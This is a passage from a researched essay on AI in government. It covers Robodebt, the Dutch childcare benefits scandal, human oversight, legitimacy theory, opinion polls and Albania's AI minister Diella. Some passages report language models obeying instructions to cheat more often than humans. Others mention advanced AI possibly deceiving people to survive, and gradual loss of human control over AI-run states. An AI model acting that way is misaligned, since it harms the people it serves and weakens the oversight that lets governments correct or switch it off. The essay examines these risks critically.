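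In this way the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by deducting money from later benefits and taking it from bank accounts. An administrative tribunal rejected the method in many cases, and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful, but the scheme continued. The tribunal could ask questions and pass judgement, but each ruling applied to only one person's debt.

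The consequences came late. According to a timeline in The Conversation, the government agreed in November 2020 to repay the A$751 million with A$112 million in interest. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement with A$475 million in compensation. He wrote that many documented deaths were connected with Robodebt. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

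Taxpayers paid these sums. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but it could penalise only those who still worked for the government. No minister resigned over the scheme while that government was in office. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission had also recommended civil and criminal investigations of politicians and officials. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the chapter is now public and the investigations are complete.

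### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and told them to repay their childcare benefits. A small error, such as a missing signature, could cost a family a whole year's benefit, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the risk factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show why a score was high, so they couldn't tell whether it reflected a problem with the application or just the applicant's nationality.

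An early estimate put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. It offered each of them at least €30,000. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children taken into care from affected parents, but this doesn't show how many were taken because of the debts.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month. But an election was only two months away, Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister until 2024. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of applicants' nationality, which in effect moved money from one part of the state to another.

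Neither case involved an advanced AI system. Robodebt did little more than divide and compare numbers, and the Dutch model only chose which applications officials would check. A modern system would probably have detected that people's incomes vary. But the cases show how many people a government can harm with software before anyone stops it, and that responsibility can get lost even without the unpredictable learning that worries Matthias. In Australia, people chose the method, received warnings about it and had the power to end it.

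### Delegation, dishonesty and blame

Delegating a task to a machine can make people less honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies of this effect with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for reporting higher numbers. When they made the report themselves, about 95% were honest.

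Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75% of those who gave it explicit rules were honest, as were about half of those who chose examples for it to learn from. A third group set a dial between accuracy and profit, and at most 16% of them were honest. They could get false reports without telling the machine to lie. A finance minister who sets a savings target for a benefits system is in a similar position, because she doesn't have to order an official to cheat anybody.

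The studies also compared language models with human agents who received written instructions. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, the models obeyed far more often than the humans. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. The stakes were small, the participants weren't officials, and the models are now old. Still, a government that replaces its civil servants with AI loses people who might refuse an unlawful order.

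It is less clear whether delegation protects officials from blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which people who harmed others escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated the decision to a machine than if they had delegated it to a person. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), by Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, reports two survey experiments with three representative American samples, in which respondents read about a judge who either followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. But following the advice didn't generally reduce the blame for a bad decision, and advice from an algorithm made no more difference than advice from other sources. The results may differ because the judge still made the final decision. If so, an official who hands over the decision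 completely might escape more blame than one who only takes advice.

### Whether human overseers catch mistakes

Many laws require a human to check what an algorithm recommends. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. The Polish clerks who questioned fewer than 1% of a system's recommendations may be an example. Green also argued that the requirement does harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use.

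Later tests give him a good deal of support. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, adding a human tended to make the decisions worse. Overseers will therefore miss errors if they rarely intervene, but may add more than they remove if they intervene often.

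However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found in three experiments in the Netherlands that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. But 1,345 civil servants who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal didn't show this bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination, so training might help too, at least for a while.

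Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. For benefit decisions, for example, the agency could insert known errors into a few hundred cases and count how many the officials catch. If they catch only 10%, the agency shouldn't describe their approval as a safeguard.

### Remedies and their limits

Legislatures have long handed power to agencies that know more than they do and may stray from the purpose they were given. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from how American administrative law handles this problem. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must announce proposed rules, let the public comment and give its true reasons,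 not plausible ones that it makes up later. Courts can check that it has done this even when they can't tell whether a rule is good.

Caputo describes the analysis as preliminary, and it concerns decisions about how to govern AI, such as when a company should test its systems for risks. But much of it also applies to other policy. For instance, Parliament could let a system allocate midwives between hospitals but keep the power to decide whether to close a ward.

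A government could also name one person who must answer for each system. When Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, its prime minister remained responsible for it. The person named needs the power to stop the system and enough time and knowledge to check it. Otherwise, they would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Schmitz and Bryson likewise hold that a bureaucracy should use AI only if the people who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly.

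People should get reasons for decisions about them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, as well as public rules and a log of every change to them. In the Robodebt example, a letter explaining that the government had divided the woman's annual income by 26 would have shown her what had gone wrong. With a more complex system, the reason in the letter may not be the real one. Auditors can test this on a sample of cases by changing the fact given as the reason and seeing whether the decision changes.

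Anyone who disagrees with the reasons should be able to appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Abiri wants an impartial second review with published timelines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Australia's tribunal corrected individual debts but not the rule that produced them.

Two hours of human review for each of the 433,000 people in Robodebt would have taken 866,000 hours, the work of about 120 full-time officials for as long as the scheme ran. At an assumed A$100 an hour, this would have cost about A$87 million, less than a fifth of the compensation that Beach approved. Appeals, however, help only people who make them, and someone who is ill or afraid of the authorities may not. Reviewers may repeat the system's answer if they see it first, so they should reach their own decision before looking at it.

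Outside auditors can find patterns that no single appeal would reveal, such as a model flagging foreigners more often. But Bovens points out that audit offices usually can't enforce their recommendations and depend on parliament to put pressure on ministers. An audit also covers only the version tested, so a major update should require a new audit.

Finally, a system's powers can expire unless parliament renews them. Rost makes regular renewal a condition of the limited AI authority he examines, and cites ancient Rome as a precedent. The Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and immediately resigned. But renewal can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Requiring new evidence before each renewal would help, as long as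 the government can still manage without the system.

### Elected leaders aren't very accountable either

Defenders of AI government can object that most politicians would fail these tests too. Voters judge several years of decisions with a single vote, and they often reward the wrong things. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness saved about 15 dollars in later damage, but they found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief and not on preparedness. Robodebt also continued for more than four years under ministers who had to face elections.

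A system that recorded every input and decision could be easier to inspect than a cabinet. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm estimated need from past spending. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The researchers could show this because they had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' records. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Finding and correcting the same bias in the private judgements of thousands of doctors would have been much harder.

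Schmitz and Bryson agree that AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent and even more legitimate, but they add that a digital system doesn't necessarily keep the records needed or prevent people from altering them. Good records would be just as useful in a government where AI only advises ministers. After the baby's death, parliament could learn from the records what information the system had used to close the ward, but it would still need a person to question and perhaps dismiss. Elections, for all their faults, also let people remove a government without proving that it made a mistake.

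### Why the off switch may stop working

A country that can't punish an AI system can at least switch it off, if people can take over its work. Suppose the system has run the hospitals for 15 years, and the planners who used to decide how many midwives each ward needed have retired without trained successors. Parliament could still vote to switch the system off, but nobody would know how many midwives to send to each ward.

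Skills may fade faster than that. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

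A government can also lose its bargaining power. Schmitz and Bryson warn that an AI system on which a government depends could become a tool for blackmail or ransom. The supplier might go bankrupt or lose interest in the product. A ministry that would need five years to change suppliers will probably pay a tenfold price increase that it could refuse if switching took a month.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this concern from ministries to citizens in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states have served their citizens partly because states have depended on them. A government that needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army has to take strikes, protests and elections seriously. If AI did most of the work, the state could get its revenue from the owners of the AI systems and fill many of its posts with AI. People might keep the right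 to vote to switch the system off, but have less power to make the government respect the result. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, through a series of steps that each looked like a sensible way to save money.

The paper compares this future with countries that live on oil revenue, where governments often need little from their citizens and give them little say. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from people's work. Pensioners in many countries also keep their political influence after they stop earning wages. But most Norwegian adults of working age have jobs, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so we can't learn much from either example about a society that hardly needs anybody's work.

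Another reply is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn people in time and help them keep control. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up essay, Kulveit compares such replies to a shell game because they move the hard part of the problem elsewhere without solving it. The loyal systems would need protection from governments and companies that wanted them to keep quiet. However, the original argument is a forecast about a whole civilisation, and nobody has measured how quickly people would lose influence or how hard it would be to regain it.

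A government can protect its ability to withdraw from an AI system by practising working without it. In 2013 the American aviation regulator responded to a similar problem with autopilots by encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. A health ministry could run its hospitals without the AI system for one week a year, using its own planners and data that other software can read. It would have to accept worse decisions that week and pay planners whom it seldom needs. But if the ministry couldn't get through the week, parliament would find out while there was still time to train more planners. The people who carry out a shutdown shouldn't depend on the system or its supplier. The law should also set out what happens after a shutdown, for example that last year's hospital budgets apply until parliament passes new ones.

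## Judging whether such a system may rightfully govern

Suppose an AI system finds out what people want, correctly predicts what its policies will do, and for ten years governs better than any parliament has. Then it raises the pension age from 67 to 69, and a 60-year-old bricklayer with bad knees has to work two years longer than he planned. He may accept that the pension fund was running out of money and that 69 was the best available option, but still ask what gives the system the right to impose it on him.

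The bricklayer is asking about legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) observes that critics of automated decision systems often invoke legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy on the subject. Philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from, and under some of their theories the bricklayer has no grounds for complaint.

### Results, procedures or both

Danaher sorts the theories into three schools. *Pure instrumentalists* judge a way of making decisions only by its consequences, such as less crime or greater wellbeing. If 69 is the best pension age and the system reliably finds such answers, they would tell the bricklayer that the system has every right to decide. *Pure proceduralists* think it is hard to know the best outcome in advance, so they judge how a society reaches its decisions. They might hold that, even if 69 is correct, the bricklayer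 has a complaint unless he could follow the decision-making and contribute to it. *Mixed* theories consider both results and procedure.

Danaher prefers a mixed theory because the pure ones lead to odd conclusions. Judging only by results would allow a court to treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, while judging only by procedure would allow a respectful hearing to justify a decision that was clearly going to end badly. It can also be hard to classify something as procedure or result. A witness's suffering is part of how the court gathers evidence but also one of the results, and a mixed theory counts it either way.

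The drawback is that anyone who holds a mixed theory has to weigh the two against each other. The bricklayer now has a solvent pension fund but no longer has a say, and there is no formula for working out how far the fund makes up for that loss.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

If results matter, it seems natural to put the people who know most about them in charge. The philosopher David Estlund calls this *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. He treats it as a threat, because people who care about results may find themselves committed to it. Danaher sets out the argument in four steps:

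1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about these outcomes.
3. If there are such people, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, in any society, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

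The first two steps are hard to reject. A pension system that leaves old people hungry has failed however people voted on it, and an actuary knows more than most people about how to prevent that. Estlund resists the move from knowledge to authority. A doctor may know what her patient ought to eat, but this doesn't entitle her to force him to eat it. Estlund thinks that people with power over others must be able to justify how they make decisions, using reasons that those others can understand and couldn't reasonably reject. Experts may fail this condition, because some can't explain how they know what they know and others can explain it only to fellow experts. People may also reasonably distrust any elite that claims to know best.

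Brennan argues for restricting the vote to competent citizens. He grants that people can reasonably object to being ruled in this way, but considers it a smaller injustice than incompetent rule. Estlund considers the objection decisive. They disagree about how much weight a reasonable objection should carry, so making the ruler more intelligent wouldn't settle the dispute.

Estlund had a stable group of people in mind. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out that the group could change from one question to the next, because people may know best about only one subject or only for a short time. On this wider definition, a society moves towards epistocracy whenever it favours a decision-maker for knowing better. Danaher uses this definition to ask what happens when that decision-maker is software.

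### The threat of algocracy

His argument about algorithms is shorter:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. As governments rely more on algorithms, people have less scope to do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher distinguishes opacity from the more familiar worry about hidden systems. A system is *hidden* if it collects and uses people's data covertly, without their consent. It is *opaque* if people can't follow the reasoning behind its results. A pension system could be one without being the other. If it secretly read everyone's medical records and applied a simple formula to them, it would be hidden but easy to understand once exposed. If it used only data that people had willingly given, and the government published all its code, it could still be opaque, because nobody can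 read millions of learned numbers and see why they produce a particular result. Privacy laws address covert data collection but do little to make a system's reasoning easier to follow.

His main example comes from Amazon's warehouses. Warehouse staff have traditionally stored similar goods together so that anyone could find an item. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, which saves space and time but leaves very different products side by side. Workers know the purpose of the arrangement, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them. Danaher fears that governments could end up the same way, starting with understandable systems and gradually adding others that nobody can follow.

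Danaher thinks people need more than a rough explanation. It would not be enough for the government to tell the bricklayer that the system keeps the pension fund solvent while doing as little harm as possible. In Danaher's view, respecting people as moral equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though not every detail. The bricklayer would need to learn, for instance, that the system used the average life expectancy of the whole population. He could then object that bricklayers die younger.

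Designers could also try to build systems that people can understand. Danaher accepts that this is possible in principle but sees three obstacles. First, companies protect their software as a trade secret, and governments keep theirs secret so that people can't game it. Second, machine-learning systems develop their own rules, which their programmers often can't explain. Third, new programs run on top of old ones, so a result may depend on more software than any one person has time to take apart. The second and third obstacles are technical. A parliament could remove the first for its own systems by law, although those who benefit from secrecy would resist.

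Some also object that the programmers are the real rulers, so the problem is an old one about elites. Danaher replies that these systems can go beyond what their programmers understand, and that rule by programmers would be epistocracy (rule by those with superior knowledge) anyway.

Danaher's first premise sets a standard that present governments don't fully meet. Few citizens understand pension law, and he concedes that nobody understands the reasons for every decision that affects them. He regards our dependence on experts as a compromise we should escape if we can. That is a fair answer, but it makes legitimacy a matter of degree. The argument then shows that an opaque AI government would have less procedural legitimacy than a parliament, and someone with a mixed theory of legitimacy could still think that much better results made up for it.

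### Why resisting or adapting may not work

Danaher doubts that people could keep such systems out of government altogether, because the devices that supply the data are everywhere and part of daily life. He also doubts that they should. Tax offices, for example, are short of staff, and software can find signs of evasion in financial records that inspectors would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities by limiting the discretion of officials with unconscious biases. He suggests that some of the majority dislike automated profiling because they can no longer rely on officials being biased in their favour. Danaher does not go as far as endorsing this, since programmers can pass on their own biases, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them.

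The alternative is to keep the systems and find ways for people to keep taking part. The obvious way is human review, but it fails if the reviewers can't understand the system. If only experts can, citizens again depend on an elite. Danaher also considers drugs or implants that improve people's memory and reasoning. Modest improvements would help ordinary citizens keep up with experts, but not with software that sorts through billions of records.

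He is even less hopeful about *sousveillance*, in which citizens use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities. A recording of the official who refused the bricklayer's pension wouldn't show why the software set the age at 69.

People could also have their own AI assistants to interpret the government's systems. Danaher objects that large organisations control the best data and that most people would depend on others to build their assistants. He also expects people to defer to their assistants. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, the strongest players weren't the best partners because they were too inclined to overrule the machine. (Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.) Merging human minds with the software might restore understanding, but he considers the idea fanciful and isn't sure that people would remain separate individuals.

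His most hopeful suggestion combines a law that permits only reviewable systems with enhancements that would let ordinary people review them. He is pessimistic about getting the enhancements in time.

The idea of a personal assistant is much more practical now than when Danaher wrote, because people can ask a language model to explain a pension reform. Such an assistant helps the bricklayer understand a law that is merely long and technical. But if the system that set the pension age is opaque, the assistant's explanation of the decision can only be a guess, and a fluent guess may be harder to question than no explanation.

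### Whether a machine can owe anyone a reason

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) argues that Danaher's account is too simple. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights, and algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense.

A minister who raises the pension age and refuses to explain why wrongs a bricklayer affected by the change, because she owes him an explanation and he has a right to contest her decision. A flood that destroys his house is just as bad for him but doesn't wrong him, because a flood can't owe anybody anything. If an AI system is more like the flood than the minister in this respect, it breaks no duty by failing to explain its decisions. Volkov concludes that the standards philosophers developed for human rulers apply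 to such a system with less force, and that anyone who thinks government by it illegitimate needs a new argument. He doesn't conclude that such a government would be legitimate.

The people who install an AI system have duties to those it governs, even if the system itself has none. Suppose a minister sets the pension age by drawing a number from a hat. She wrongs the people affected, because she chose a method she could never justify to them. A parliament that lets an opaque system decide pensions does something similar, although it can at least point to the system's good record.

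Other work supports this. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a paper by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque computer systems may make this impossible. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that we can't expect citizens to abide by an algorithm's results if they could reasonably reject the standards behind it. This is Estlund's condition again, and the organisation that uses the algorithm must meet it.

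The duty to give reasons continues after the system is installed. Officials withhold the bricklayer's pension until he is 69, judges dismiss his appeal, and members of parliament leave the law in force each year. Each of them uses power over him and can owe him a reason.

Volkov's argument is stronger if these people no longer exist, as with a system whose founders died long ago, which enforces its own decisions and which nobody alive can stop. No human would then owe the bricklayer an explanation. Yet it would be strange if a government became harder to criticise as people lost the last of their control over it. Volkov seems right that this case needs a different argument, but a country now deciding whether to install such a system is not in that situation.

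### A better machine and a ruler who isn't a person

Many people defend democracy for its results, because democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully, become prosperous and limit inequality. Suppose Lechterman's algocrat, which governs by its own judgement, did better on all of these. A defender of democracy could reply that present AI systems are biased, that hackers can manipulate them, and that advanced ones might deceive people to survive. Lechterman answers that these are problems with the technology, and that once engineers had solved them, anyone who defends democracy only for its results would have to accept rule by the algocrat as a moral obligation.

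An instrumentalist can resist this conclusion in two ways. She can argue that voters can remove a bad government, so a system that usually governs better but has a small chance of becoming a permanent tyranny may be the worse choice. She can also count what people learn from taking part in politics as one of democracy's good results. But both replies depend on facts, so she would have no objection left if the system were demonstrably safe and its citizens flourished.

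Other philosophers value democracy for reasons other than its results. In a monarchy or an oligarchy, some people have more political power than others, which suggests that they are wiser or that their lives matter more. Democracy rejects this hierarchy and treats people as equals. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against the algocrat either. No one would question its superior intellect, and it wouldn't live among its subjects or expect them to bow. Its subjects would all have equally little power, so none could look down on the others.

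This is a good challenge, but it assumes that nobody controls the machine. The suppliers and officials who control a real system would have far more power than the bricklayer, which would restore the hierarchy. The argument from equality therefore still counts against realistic proposals, even if it fails against the algocrat in the thought experiment.

Lechterman considers a defence of democracy against that ideal algocrat, based on self-government. People in a democracy can see their society as something they have made. If a machine made all the laws, even excellent ones that served everybody's interests, people could reasonably feel alienated from the resulting society because they hadn't made it themselves.

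Voting may give people this, even though one vote among 50 million almost never changes the outcome and those who lose have to live under laws they opposed. People can share in an achievement without being decisive. A singer in a choir of 100 helps to give the concert, even if nobody would have noticed her absence. The choir would not have given the concert if a recording had been played instead, even if the recording had sounded better.

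Lechterman leaves open how heavily alienation should count. Many people might accept it in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice, and those treated badly under the existing democracy may already feel alienated.

### Decisions that a society must authorise

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) turns the defence from self-government into a test for such systems. He begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with legislatures that each deal with one subject, such as farming or tax. Each would have about 300 members, chosen by lot for three years, and a third of them would leave every year. Rich interest groups would gain less from influencing these members than from winning over a powerful politician. Guerrero thinks the resulting laws would be better and follow public opinion more closely.

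Slater argues that if those two qualities were all that mattered, an AI system might do better than the legislatures chosen by lot. He imagines one called Landru, after a computer that rules a planet in *Star Trek*. Landru studies data from the whole population and proposes policies that almost everyone agrees are better than what politicians produce. Politicians start to adopt its proposals routinely. Then one politician departs from Landru's advice, with bad results, and angry citizens vote in a referendum to follow Landru automatically.

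Slater thinks something is missing from this society even if Landru makes no mistakes. His example is an assistant who orders new office furniture without being asked. The employer can rightly object, even if she was about to ask for the same furniture. Similarly, it matters whether a society makes its important decisions itself, even when a machine would choose what the public would have chosen with full information.

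Slater bases this on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy. On that account, autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision, in a way that makes them responsible for how their lives go. Slater applies this to whole societies. For a law to be the public's responsibility, people must recognise it as the result of their own choices, and it must be fair to hold them to its consequences. He concludes that the public has to authorise important decisions regularly and with enough information to understand them. Since nobody can knowingly authorise a decision without access to the reasons for it, the system must be explainable. It is enough for some citizens to understand the explanation directly and pass it on to the rest.

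The bricklayer could still object that he never authorised the pension law, even if the country did. Every democratic law has opponents who could make the same objection, so it doesn't count against AI in particular. Slater assumes that a group can be autonomous in much the way a person can, but acknowledges a continuing debate about whether groups are agents at all.

### Whether a referendum would be enough

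Slater finds Landru's society lacking even though it held a referendum. A referendum on installing an AI government gives general permission, as the employer does in Slater's example when she tells her assistant to decide a wide range of matters. The assistant then no longer wrongs her by ordering furniture, but she hasn't made the decision herself and may still feel that something is missing.

Slater considers repeating the vote every 50 years. He doesn't set a minimum frequency, but he says the public needs more than an occasional say, because autonomy is a matter of how a life or a society goes over a long period. A rough calculation supports his view. If everyone could vote from 18 and lived to 80, with equal numbers of people at each age, about 81% of adults just before the second vote would never have voted on the system that governs them. With a vote every five years, that proportion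 would peak at about 8%.

The voters would also have to know what they were authorising. On the day of the referendum, nobody could tell them that the system would raise the pension age ten years later, or why. If the system were opaque, nobody could explain the decision afterwards either, and more frequent votes wouldn't solve this.

Defenders of AI government can point out that elections give general permission too. Slater counts voting for representatives as authorisation, although most voters never read the laws those representatives pass. It is hard to see why electing a party for five years would authorise its pension reform but electing an AI system for the same term wouldn't. The difference must lie in the conditions surrounding the vote, since parties publish programmes, give reasons for their laws and face rivals. An AI government that did the same, with a workable alternative on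 each ballot, would come much closer to satisfying Slater than Landru does.

An AI system would come closer still to governing rightfully if it only drafted the laws. Slater mentions Ireland, where a citizens' assembly helped set the question for a referendum on abortion, which the whole electorate then decided. An AI system could propose a pension age of 69, explain why it chose this over higher contributions, and leave the decision to a vote. People would keep the power to authorise the decision and still benefit from the system's ability to find good options.

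### What people accept

Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, but they can give designers some idea of how many people would tolerate an AI government. In IE University's 2021 survey, 51% of European respondents and over 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of respondents in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed the idea.

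The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 in each if the researchers split them evenly. A national figure could then be wrong by about six percentage points, and the European total by about two, so 51% doesn't show that most Europeans were in favour. Many people may not have had an opinion on such an unfamiliar idea, yet the British figures for and against (31% and 69%) and the American ones (40% and 60%) each add up to 100%. Either people couldn't answer "don't know" or the published results leave those answers out.

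The question also combined two proposals. According to NBC Washington, researchers asked how people would feel about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving the lost seats to an AI with access to their data. Some respondents may have supported only the reduction. In a 2020 referendum that did not involve AI, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600. IE University announced its result under a headline about replacing national MPs with "robots", which suggests a much bigger change than the one in the question.

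Support was higher among younger adults, at over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34, according to the Living Library, which reprints findings from the report. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a more recent survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these voters, 41% supported giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy, 49% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Fewer, 36%, supported letting AI determine people's rights, such as freedom of speech and religion, while 56% were opposed. Support for AI control of policy was 46% among men and 37% among women.

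The poll's main question, printed in The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve", which invited people to imagine a better system than any they had used. It then described the proposal as taking power away from most human lawmakers, which may have put off some people and attracted others who were angry with politicians. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll and presented the results as a dangerous trend. The poll can't show what older Americans think, and no earlier poll with the same wording is available to show whether support is rising.

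People have been asked about such different proposals that their answers don't form a trend. The first row below comes from the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), and the third from a study that Gudiño-Rosero cites.

| Source | People asked | What AI would do | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2019 | Europeans | Make policy decisions instead of politicians | 25% |
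| IE University survey, 2021 | Europeans | Take some seats in a smaller parliament | 51% |
| Study cited by Gudiño-Rosero, 2024 | The study's own sample | Have 25% of the weight in decisions, with 75% for politicians | Over 60% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | American likely voters under 40 | Control most public policy decisions | 41% |

The European figure doubled between 2019 and 2021, but the 2021 question was about a proposal that would keep most politicians in office, so the change in wording could explain much of the rise.

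YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found in May that 44.7% of 1,000 respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as adverts and websites. Both results make it harder to read the other polls as a sign of general enthusiasm, though neither measures support for AI in office.

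### Experiments that change how much the AI decides

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can describe the same decision to different groups and change only who makes it. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, by Starke and Lünich (2020), compared decisions by politicians alone, by AI alone and by both together. It separated three parts of perceived legitimacy: whether citizens can influence a decision, whether they can understand how it is made, and whether it produces good results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that the German participants thought AI more legitimate when it supported humans than when it replaced them, and that they consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

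In the three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, British respondents also wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise these people instead of deciding for them. The experimental evidence therefore fits the more modest proposals, in which a human approves the pension age, much better than it fits Landru.

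*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found in an experiment that reading about the clear benefits of AI in government raised people's trust in government but weakened their sense of control, even though the AI handled only routine tasks. Descriptions that drew attention to the problems of delegating work to AI lowered trust compared with a description of human officials. A government that advertises only the benefits may therefore win support that falls once people think about those problems.

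*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a Belgian experiment in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people judged human decision-makers more harshly after researchers had prompted them to think about AI ones. A survey that describes an AI government before asking about politicians could therefore make the politicians look worse.

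A government can also make a decision seem more legitimate without changing it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their preferences, but using the display made them regard the decisions as more legitimate and increased their trust. If the bricklayer learned how younger workers struggle to pay their pension contributions, he might have a good reason to accept the higher age. But the same display could also lead him to accept a decision he ought to contest.

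A survey would be more useful if researchers asked about a particular decision, such as the pension age, and stated who could overrule the system. The questions would compare the system with the existing parliament and include a "don't know" option. Researchers could tell half the sample that the AI recommends a pension age to parliament and the other half that it sets the age itself. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much people care about parliament keeping the final decision.

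## Checking a real case: Albania's AI minister and earlier attempts

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system the title of minister. According to Dawn, Prime Minister Edi Rama said the system, Diella, would make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. He promised that tenders would become "100-percent corruption-free". If Diella had taken over this part of a minister's job, its results would be useful evidence about government by AI.

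### From website assistant to cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. People told it which document they needed, and it directed them to the right service. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en*). A later version had a voice and an animated figure in traditional dress, both based on the actress Anila Bisha.

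Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is one of the main obstacles. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports Rama's argument that technology has no friends, doesn't accept a coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where it is hard to keep dealings completely fair.

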